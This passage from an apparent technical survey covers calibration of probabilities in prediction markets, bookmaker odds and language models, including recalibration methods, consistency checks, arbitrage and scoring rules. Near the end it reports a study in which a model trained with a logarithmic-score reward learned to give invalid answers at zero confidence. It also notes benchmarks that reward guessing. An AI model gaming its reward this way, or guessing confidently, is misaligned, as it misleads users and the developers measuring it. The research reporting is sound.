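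Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions try to limit their losses by paying too much for the other side. This would make the likely winner too expensive and produce a slope below 1.

How the study measures time may explain at least part of the result. It counts the last ten minutes back from the close of trading, which coincides with the end of the game. Suppose a hockey team is one goal behind with five minutes left, and its contract costs 20 cents. If the team fails to score, the game ends on time and the trade falls in the last ten minutes. If it equalises, the game goes to overtime and the same trade may fall in an earlier group. The last ten minutes would then contain too few comebacks. A trader couldn't profit from the resulting correction, because nobody knows during the game whether it will go to overtime.

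### Recalibrating a model's confidence

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts how Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks can become overconfident in training. They corrected the networks' probabilities with a single temperature fitted to past answers. This works well if the probabilities are too extreme but otherwise sensible.

Temperature scaling fails when a model is nearly certain of answers that are mostly wrong. Any confidence above 50% has a positive logit, which stays positive when divided by a temperature, so the corrected confidence can't fall below 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced Gemma 3 1B's expected calibration error on science questions from 0.687 to 0.262. Platt scaling, which can also shift the logit, reduced it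 to 0.030.

When the same study tested 11 models on two tasks, isotonic regression merged an average of about 20 stated confidence levels into about five, sometimes into one. If most answers have the same corrected confidence, someone who wants to check the least certain tenth can't pick them out. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found that Platt scaling worked better than temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

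Recalibrating with a single curve doesn't improve a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a positive slope, Platt scaling keeps all answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), Platt scaling reduced one confidence score's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it lowered the Brier scores of four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three trained models by at most 0.007. Much of the advantage of training had therefore been better calibration, which Platt scaling could provide by fitting only two numbers.

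### Forecasts of real events

Language models often overstate their confidence on exam questions, but some understate it when they forecast events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten model-driven agents search the news and each produce a forecast. A supervising model then looks for disagreements and searches for facts that would settle them. The system's forecasts tended to stay too close to 50%, for instance at 60% when about 85% was justified.

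Alur and colleagues therefore multiply the logit by √3, about 1.73, a value they took from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their own questions. They also compared several fitted corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability. The table gives the Brier scores. Without correction, the score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted to the same set of questions | Fitted to a different set |
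|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column, Alur and colleagues fitted the correction for each question without using that question. When they fitted the corrections to a different set of questions, Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement and isotonic regression lost almost all of its own. Platt scaling loses less on a new set because it has only two fitted numbers, so it can't fit the peculiarities of one set as closely as isotonic regression, which fits a free curve.

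Alur and colleagues attribute the AI system's hedging to post-training, but human forecasts needed a similar correction. On the same questions, the best slope was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

Combining opinions can by itself cause underconfidence. When the two traders in the earlier example each reached 80% from independent evidence, their combined evidence justified 94%, which corresponds to doubling the logit of 80%, a slope of 2. If both had learned the same fact, 80% would be right and the slope should be 1. The best slope depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and ten runs of one model probably share a lot.

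*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied a slope of √3 to forecasts by a later model, GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score got 1.7% worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. That small change could be chance, but there is no sign of the 5.6% improvement from the 2025 study. The model, the questions and the search system had all changed, so it isn't clear which change explains the different result. Averaging ten runs did improve the score, by 6.6%.

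Questions from different sources may also need different corrections. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that its model was overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. It proposes a correction with one slope for all sources and a separate shift for each. But a shift can only correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low. If "overconfident" means that the forecasts were too far from 50%, each source needs its own slope.

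### Combining models with markets

The best forecasting systems are now about as accurate as expert humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme values, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*.

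The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to newer questions.

A model can improve a market price even if its own forecasts are worse. Suppose that, among contracts trading at 70 cents, the model gives half of them a 55% chance and the other half 85%. The first half pay out 65% of the time and the second half 75%. Overall, 70% pay out, so the market is calibrated and recalibrating its prices would change nothing. Within each half, the market price is off by 5 points and the model's forecast by 10. But a mixture of two-thirds market and one-third model gives 65% and 75%, which match the payout rates.

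Alur and colleagues found weights close to these on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology from a large prediction market. The Brier score was 0.126 for the AIA Forecaster, 0.111 for the market price and 0.106 for the mixture. The questions come from only 322 contracts, each on five dates, so the best weight is rather uncertain. On 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster alone beat the market (0.075 against 0.097), and mixing in the price didn't help.

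Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) repeated the exercise in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* with four weaker language models that couldn't search the web. They used 4,974 questions for which a market, a crowd or a statistical model had already made a forecast. They recalibrated those forecasts first so that the language models wouldn't get credit for a correction that could be made without them. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the existing forecasts with those of all four language models improved the score by 3.35%.

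The improvement was largest where few people had taken part. The models received a total weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was close to zero. Showing the model the existing forecast before it made its own roughly halved the value of combining the two. A later test on 1,173 new questions showed a similar gain, but the confidence interval included zero.

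### How many outcomes a fit needs

The number of independent events limits how precisely one can estimate a correction. If the raw numbers are already calibrated and spread evenly between 5% and 95%, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 2.2/√n, where n is the number of independent events. The table shows how far chance alone could move the slope, and what a raw 70% would then become if the shift is zero.

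| Independent events | 95% range of the fitted slope | What 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 to 1.43 | 62% to 77% |
| 500 | 0.81 to 1.19 | 66% to 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 68% to 72% |

With 100 events, a correction can easily do more harm than good unless the distortion is large. Five hundred events are enough to detect the slope of 1.83 that Le found for politics, but not a slope of 1.1. Estimating the shift takes about as many events as estimating the slope. Correcting separately for each subject and time to close requires that many events in every group, and having more trades or daily prices doesn't make up for having too few events.

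Partial pooling is a sensible compromise between fitting all sources together and fitting each one separately. Tiwari and colleagues leave the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. They then estimate one set of weights for all sources together and another for each source, and give the source's own estimate a share of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions. That share is 50% for a source with 50 resolved questions and 90% for one with 450. The same approach would work for slopes. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) instead fits a separate Platt curve to each group of similar tasks, which makes sense only if every group has a long record.

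### When the record is out of date

A fitted correction works only if new numbers have the same errors as old ones. Those errors can differ even between contracts on the same subject. For political contracts more than a month from closing, Le estimates a slope of 1.73 on Kalshi but 1.08 on Polymarket. A price of 70 cents becomes 81% with the first slope and 71% with the second.

Market errors can also disappear because people learn about them. If 70-cent political favourites really win 83% of the time, traders who know this will buy them until the price rises. Anyone who still applies the old slope will then turn an accurate 83-cent price into an estimate of 95%. Bürgi and colleagues' straight-line estimate of the bias fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025, and Le leaves open whether the slopes are stable over time.

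A language model's errors don't shrink just because users notice them, and they stay much the same unless the model, prompt or search tools change. But developers replace models often, and a correction for the old version may be wrong for the new one. The √3 slope is an example of this risk. Even a single model may need opposite corrections for different tasks, as the differences between exam questions and forecasts show.

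Researchers can build a track record faster for a model than for a market. They can ask a new model about hundreds of events that took place after its training data ends and check its answers against the outcomes in a few days, whereas today's traders already know who won last year's elections. But the model may also find out the answers. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions asked at least 31 days after a model's knowledge cutoff, and gave it no access to search. Alur and colleagues allowed search, and estimated that about 1.65% of the search results revealed something from after the forecast date. Removing every suspicious result changed their Brier score by only 0.0002.

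## Making related numbers consistent: bookmaker margins and arbitrage tests

If several numbers concern related events, we can use the rules of probability to find errors in them without the record of outcomes that recalibration needs. Suppose a bookmaker charges 60, 30 and 20 cents for claims that each pay $1 on one of the three possible results of a football match. The prices add up to $1.10, so they can't all be probabilities.

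The excess of 0.10 is the bookmaker's margin. Someone who buys all three claims pays $1.10 to get back $1, a loss of 9.1%. Many online guides put this loss at 10%. Whelan's *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* corrects this error, which grows with the margin. When the prices add up to 1.50, the loss is 33%, not 50%.

### Three ways to remove a margin

Proportional scaling divides every price by the total, here 1.10. Whelan points out in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* that this gives exactly the right probabilities if the bookmaker takes the same percentage from every bet.

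The power method raises every price to the same exponent k, chosen so that the results add up to 1:

0.60^k + 0.30^k + 0.20^k = 1

The exponent is about 1.107. An exponent above 1 shrinks small numbers by a larger percentage than large ones, so the method assumes a favorite–longshot bias. In this example, the exponent implies that bets on the favorite lose about 5% on average and bets on the longshot about 16%.

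Shin's method comes from the 1992 version of the insider model. A share z of the money comes from insiders who know the result. All other bettors are certain that one particular outcome will happen, and the share who are certain of each outcome equals its real chance p. The bookmaker's best price for an outcome is then proportional to √(zp + (1−z)p²). If the bookmaker also breaks even, each price π satisfies

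(1−z)p² + zp = π² / B

where B is the sum of the prices. One tries values of z until the probabilities add up to 1, which here happens at about 5.1%.

| Result | Price | Proportional | Power | Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.264 | 0.268 |
| Longshot | 0.20 | 0.182 | 0.168 | 0.171 |

The 5.1% is a poor estimate of insider betting. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) traces the problem to the assumption that bookmakers break even, but Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, kept 11.8% of the money bet with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2023. When the margin is large, the formula yields an estimate of insider betting high enough for insiders' winnings to cancel out the bookmaker's profit. For professional tennis and European football, it implies that people who know the winner account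 for 3% to 6% of the money bet, which is implausible.

In Shin's own model, the three prices in the example could come from either of two bookmakers, and no calculation on the prices can show which. Proportional scaling is exactly right if the bookmaker faces no insiders and keeps 9.1% of the stakes, while Shin's method is right if the bookmaker faces 5.1% insiders and keeps nothing.

With only two outcomes, Shin's method subtracts the same amount from each price. In the earlier inflation contract, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72, so the method gives 30% and 70%. The 30% is also the midpoint between the bid and the ask for Yes. Proportional scaling gives 30.8% for Yes and the power method gives 29.6%, so the choice of method hardly matters when the margin is this small.

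### Choosing a method for real odds

Proportional scaling is the most common method, but it usually leaves favourites' probabilities too low and longshots' too high. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that it produces biased probabilities, and that the choice between proportional scaling, Shin's method and regression models could reverse conclusions about how uncertain matches were.

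The best method can vary even between bets on the same match. In *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, Whelan and Hegarty (2025) compared ordinary bets on a home win, away win or draw with Asian handicap bets, which give the weaker team a head start. The ordinary odds had a favorite–longshot bias. The handicap odds from the same bookmakers did not, since average returns didn't depend on a bet's chance of winning. Proportional scaling therefore suits the handicap odds, and a method that takes more from longshots suits the ordinary ones. Finding this difference required match results as well as prices.

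The power method resembles temperature scaling, which also raises each probability to a power but then divides by the total. An exponent of 1.107 corresponds to a temperature of 0.90. Temperature scaling fits the exponent to past outcomes, while the power method uses whatever exponent makes the adjusted prices add up to 1. If the exponent fitted to past outcomes were 1.5, the corrected probabilities in the example would be 0.647, 0.229 and 0.124, much further from the prices than the results of any of the three methods.

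The power method's exponent measures the margin, not the bias. If competition halves a bookmaker's margin, the exponent moves closer to 1, even if bettors judge longshots no better than before. If an exchange's midpoints already add up to 1, all three methods leave them unchanged, however biased they are. With a long enough record, it makes sense to remove the margin first and then recalibrate the adjusted prices.

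### When a model's probabilities don't add up

A language model asked separately about three candidates could also answer 60%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 110%. Dividing each number by the total again makes them add up to 100%, and Xie and colleagues apply the same proportional scaling to token probabilities. Shin's reasoning does not apply, because the model's answers include no bookmaker's margin and no insiders bet against them.

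The power method can behave oddly when a model's numbers add up to less than 1. Answers of 50%, 25% and 15% need an exponent of about 0.90, which turns them into 53%, 29% and 18%. The longshot rises by a fifth and the favourite by only 7%. There is evidence that longshots need a different correction in bookmakers' odds, but whether they do in a model's answers would have to be checked against outcomes. The total may also be below 1 for a good reason, such as a fourth candidate whom nobody asked about.

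Subtracting the same amount from each number is the only one of these repairs that is certain to improve the Brier score. In the example, it gives 56.7%, 26.7% and 16.7%. The sum of the three squared errors falls by only 0.0033 whichever candidate wins, and that is the largest gain that making the numbers add up to 1 can guarantee here. Proportional scaling can make the score worse. If the favourite wins, it raises the sum from 0.290 to 0.314. Subtraction can push very small probabilities below zero, and these then have to be set to zero and the others adjusted again.

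### The Dutch book argument

In the earlier Dutch book, a person was sure to lose money because their prices for an event and its opposite added up to $1.10. The Dutch book argument also applies to conditional probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning the primary, a 60% chance of winning the general election if they win the primary, and a 40% chance of winning both. The last number should be 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%. An arbitrageur can make these trades with the forecaster:

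- sell a claim to $1 if the candidate wins both elections, for 40 cents;
- buy a claim to $1 if the candidate wins the general election, for 60 cents, with a refund if they lose the primary;
- buy a claim to 60 cents if the candidate wins the primary, for 30 cents.

The arbitrageur initially pays out 50 cents more than they take in. If the candidate loses the primary, the arbitrageur gets a 60-cent refund. If the candidate wins only the primary, the third claim pays 60 cents. If the candidate wins both, the arbitrageur receives $1.60 and owes $1, so the profit is 10 cents in all three cases.

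The three probabilities contradict each other even if the forecaster never bets and so never loses the 10 cents. The second and third claims together reproduce the claim on both elections for 30 cents, but the forecaster values that same claim at 40 cents when asked about it directly, so at least one of the probabilities must be wrong.

### Scoring a model by the arbitrage it allows

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this argument into a test. They generated sets of logically related questions, asked a model each question separately, and calculated how much an arbitrageur could be sure of earning from the answers.

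The arbitrageur trades with an imaginary market maker who starts at the model's probabilities. Moving a probability from f to g earns ln(g/f) dollars if the event occurs and ln((1−g)/(1−f)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The second answer implies 40% for the event, so the arbitrageur moves both estimates of the event's probability to about 45%, the midpoint of 50% and 40% in logits. Together, the two trades earn about 1 cent whether or not the event occurs.

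The profit is also the amount by which the repaired probabilities are certain to reduce the total penalty −ln(x), where x is now the probability given to what happened. An error of the same size allows a larger profit when it is near 0 or 1. For example, answers of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by 10 points, just as 50% and 60% do, but they allow a profit of nearly 6 cents.

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks and counted a failure when the profit was at least 1 cent. The table gives the failure rates of OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The last two columns give the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score across forecasters, so a high positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

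| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0, if higher) and the smaller of P(A), P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
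| Or | P(A or B) between the larger of P(A), P(B) and their sum (or 1, if lower) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

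For all checks together, the correlations were 0.62 on the forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. A simpler measure, the models' error rate on the college part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may just reflect that better models do better at everything. The sample is also small, with only eight models from 2024, tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, and it excludes forecasters that did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

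The two conditional checks are the most promising. They and the "but" check had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question fails these three but passes the other seven, so those seven are unlikely to be good measures of accuracy.

### Repairing a model by arbitrage

If the arbitrageur's prices are consistent, one could use them as forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built such a system on GPT-4o mini. For each question, it generated related questions, collected the model's answers and returned the arbitraged probability. Some versions repeated the process up to four times.

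The system became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but neither its consistency on other checks nor the accuracy of its forecasts reliably improved. Even on the same check, one round of repair may not remove the inconsistency. If the system gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three successive paraphrases of a question, averaging each forecast with the next gives about 55% and 65%, which still disagree.

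The guarantee of a lower penalty doesn't contradict this result, because it covers the whole set of related questions and the user cares about only one. If a model gives a good answer to "Will the bill pass?" and a poor one to "Will the bill fail to pass?", averaging the two makes the good answer worse. Averaging also leaves in place any mistake the answers share. The experiment covered only three of the ten checks on one small model, so other repairs or newer models could do better. A large inconsistency is still a useful sign that at least one answer should be rechecked.

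### Arbitrage on Polymarket

On an exchange, arbitrageurs can keep related prices consistent. Suppose Yes contracts traded at 60, 30 and 20 cents on three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. The matching No contracts would cost 40, 70 and 80 cents, or $1.90 in total. Two of the three would pay out, so buying all three would earn 10 cents before fees. If the Yes prices added up to less than $1, buying every Yes would earn the difference. A bookmaker can keep a margin because customers can't sell claims on the same terms.

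Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that Polymarket users earned $39.6 million from arbitrage on markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from trading Yes and No on the same contract, and $29 million came from trading across sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, mostly by buying No.

Only about $95,000 came from separate but logically linked markets. Suppose one market sells "Republican wins" at 50 cents, and another sells every possible Republican winning margin for a total of 45 cents. Buying every margin, plus No in the first market, costs 95 cents and pays $1 whoever wins. To find such links, Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. It marked 1,576 pairs as dependent, but after further checks only 13 fitted their definition of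 arbitrage. They compared only markets with the same end date and topic, so they probably missed some.

The $39.6 million is almost certainly too high as an estimate of riskless profit. Saguillo and colleagues combined purchases that an account made within about an hour, even if the account skipped unlikely outcomes. A trader who buys one contract, waits 40 minutes and then buys the rest at better prices has taken a risk while waiting.

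*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) counted only complete sets bought within ten minutes and No contracts that a trader bought and converted within about ten seconds. It found $291,424 for the same year, about 1% of the $29 million. It excluded trades on a single contract because Polymarket's Yes and No offers are two views of one order book. In a week of data with 308 million messages, the two views matched except for 20 isolated glitches.

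Their strict rules miss some real arbitrage, such as sets that took 15 minutes to assemble. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which Yes contracts were too cheap relative to the matching No contracts, and only 36 of the reverse. Of 624 episodes they timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. A trader who buys every No can convert the set to cash immediately, while one who buys every Yes must wait for settlement. A plausible reason that underpriced Yes sets persist is that the interest lost by waiting may exceed the profit.

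### Parlays on Kalshi

Parlays make up 87% of the more than 7 million markets that Kalshi has listed, according to Bartlett and O'Hara. If the events in a parlay (its legs) are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the parlay's probability. For example, two independent legs at 60% and 50% give 30%.

Moshrefi compared this product with the actual price in 12,639 parlay trades over 15 days in spring 2026. Every leg came from a different game and had between 30 minutes and four hours left, a range in which single-game prices were well calibrated.

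| Number of legs | Median ratio of parlay price to product of legs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

Short parlays thus cost what their legs imply, and only long ones are clearly too expensive. The figures for the longest parlays are rough. The prices of eleven 70-cent legs multiply to about 2 cents, so a half-cent difference changes the ratio by 25%. The leg prices could also be up to five minutes old.

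Moshrefi also found that parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time, and those priced at 40 cents about 30%. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because a 30-cent parlay usually has few legs, and it should win 30% of the time if its price is the product of the prices of calibrated, independent legs. Bettors may have chosen legs that were overpriced, even though prices were right on average. The shortfall could also be bad luck, because thousands of parlays on two weeks of games share many of the same legs, and losses by a few popular teams would make many parlays lose at once. The price ratios are stronger evidence because they don't depend on who won.

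An overpriced parlay doesn't necessarily allow a Dutch book. With legs at 60 and 50 cents, any parlay price from 10 to 50 cents is coherent, because the rules of probability alone don't require the games to be independent. A seller who thinks 35 cents is too much expects a profit but may lose on any particular parlay, so this markup is harder to remove than the markup on a set of exclusive outcomes whose prices add up to $1.10.

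### Coherent prices that are wrong

Arbitrageurs can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing anything about an election, so their trades can't correct prices that are consistent but wrong. If Yes costs 70 cents and No costs 30 in a political market, there is no arbitrage to make. Yet Le estimates that political contracts on Kalshi priced at 70 cents a few days before the close won 75% to 83% of the time.

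## Rewarding accurate probabilities: scoring rules in markets and in model training

Prices become accurate as well as consistent only if people who know something about the events have a reason to reveal it. A proper scoring rule gives them a reason, because they earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. An automated market maker can use such a rule to pay traders, and developers can use one to train language models.

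### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability c and reports x. The Brier penalty is (1−x)² if the event occurs and x² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

c(1−x)² + (1−c)x² = (x−c)² + c(1−c)

The quadratic (Brier) score penalizes a forecaster who reports probability x by (1−x)² if the event happens and by x² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is c therefore expects a penalty of c(1−x)² + (1−c)x², which equals (x−c)² + c(1−c) because both expressions multiply out to x² − 2cx + c. Only (x−c)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when x = c, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.22 for 80% and 0.30 for 100%.

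Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

### Grades that reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't ask for a probability and give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

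The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns an average of

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper mistakenly gives 2 points for 75%, but that deduction belongs to a target of 67%.)

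Deducting points for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a target of 50%. The table shows the share of wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, and what the scores would be with a target of 75%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with 1 point deducted | Score with 3 points deducted |
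|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 54 | 45 |

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of all. The figures in the table imply about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1.

These rates measure how readily a model guesses, and they are much higher than the share of its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and got about a quarter of those wrong. Comparisons over time also need care because the test has changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but on an older version of the test that included easier questions.

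Some rankings now discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the firm's main index and avoiding guesses a 5% weight. With these weights, if a model is right on 60% of questions and guesses wrong on half of the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if that guess has at least a 77% chance of being right.

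### A market maker that pays by score

In 2003, the economist Robin Hanson published the logarithmic market scoring rule, which lets people trade without an order book. An automated market maker sells contracts on every outcome at prices that depend on how many it has already sold. Write q_i for the number of contracts sold on outcome i (not a risk-neutral probability here). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) gives the cost function and the price:

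C = b · ln(Σ exp(q_j/b))

price of outcome i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

Each trader pays the amount by which their purchase increases C. The constant b determines how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Suppose there are two outcomes, b is 100, and nobody has bought anything yet. C is 100 × ln 2 = $69.31, and both prices are 50 cents. A trader who thinks Yes has a 70% chance buys 84.73 Yes contracts. This raises C to 100 × ln(e^0.8473 + 1) = $120.40, so the trader pays $51.08, or about 60 cents per contract. The price of Yes is now 70 cents. If Yes wins, the contracts pay $84.73, and the trader makes a profit of $33.65. If No wins, the trader loses the $51.08.

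The profit equals 100 × ln(0.70/0.50) and the loss equals 100 × ln(0.30/0.50). In general, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, a trader receives the change in the logarithmic score, which is b times the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This trader does best by moving the price to exactly 70 cents:

| Price of Yes after the trade | Profit if Yes wins | Profit if No wins | Average profit if Yes has a 70% chance |
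|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | $18.23 | −$22.31 | $6.07 |
| 70 cents | $33.65 | −$51.08 | $8.23 |
| 80 cents | $47.00 | −$91.63 | $5.41 |

The market maker's loss depends only on the winning outcome's opening and closing prices, because each trader starts where the previous one stopped. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the loss as b times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price. The closing price can't exceed $1, so the loss in this example is at most $69.31. With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the maximum is b × ln n. The maximum is larger if the winner started as a longshot. If it opened at 1 cent, the market maker could lose up to $461.

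The market's operator therefore pays for information, up to a known limit. Market makers on Kalshi have no such sponsor, so they must make back from mistaken traders what they lose to informed ones.

The price formula is the softmax that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, with the number of contracts sold replacing the scores and b replacing the temperature. Doubling b to 200 would flatten the prices, so the same 84.7 contracts would move Yes only to 60 cents. Pre-training also uses the logarithmic score, through cross-entropy, but the market pays each trader only for improving on the previous price, so a trader who knows no more than the market cannot expect to profit.

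A market maker can use other scoring rules. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, Chen and Pennock showed that every scoring rule has an equivalent cost function. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) gives a quadratic example, in which a trader's expected gain is again highest when the price equals their belief.

### When traders don't reveal their beliefs

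The table assumes that traders can afford any trade and care only about their average profit. A trader with $20 could raise the price from 50 cents to at most 59, however likely they thought the event was.

Risk aversion also makes traders stop before the price reaches their own probability. With logarithmic utility, the trader who believes 70% would stop at about 60 cents if their total wealth were $100, and at about 68 cents if it were $1,000. The trader's own pricing kernel determines where they stop, so a proper scoring rule doesn't eliminate risk premia.

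Some traders have a stake in the price itself. Suppose a campaign donor believes that a candidate has a 50% chance but wants the market to show 60%. With b = 100, moving the price from 50% to 60% costs the donor $2.04 on average, and moving it to 55% costs 50 cents. Small exaggerations carry little expected penalty under any smooth proper scoring rule, because the expected penalty is nearly flat around the honest report. The next trader who believes 50% can earn the same $2.04 on average by moving the price back, but the displayed probability is wrong until someone does. A larger b raises the cost of manipulation proportionally, but it also raises the sponsor's possible loss.

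Contests that reward only the best score can encourage forecasters to report probabilities much further from what they believe. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the best Brier score wins $100. If they all report 70%, they share the prize and get $10 each. If only one reports 71% instead, that forecaster wins the whole $100 if the event occurs, which is worth $70 on average. This incentive is weaker in contests with many questions, but a forecaster who has fallen behind still has a reason to report extreme probabilities.

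### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has the same flaw as right-or-wrong tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence x, and used the reward

reward = right − (x − right)²

where "right" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence is p, by the proof above. The average reward is then p − p(1−p) = p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

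The logarithmic score doesn't guarantee this when it replaces the Brier score in the reward. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns an average of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero, which is more than the average for any accurately rated answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and was asked to predict the next one, but it could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. After training with the logarithmic score, it gave invalid answers almost every time, so it had zero accuracy but perfect calibration.

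In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both of these paragraphs were removed from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with averages over six sets of questions on other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
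|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

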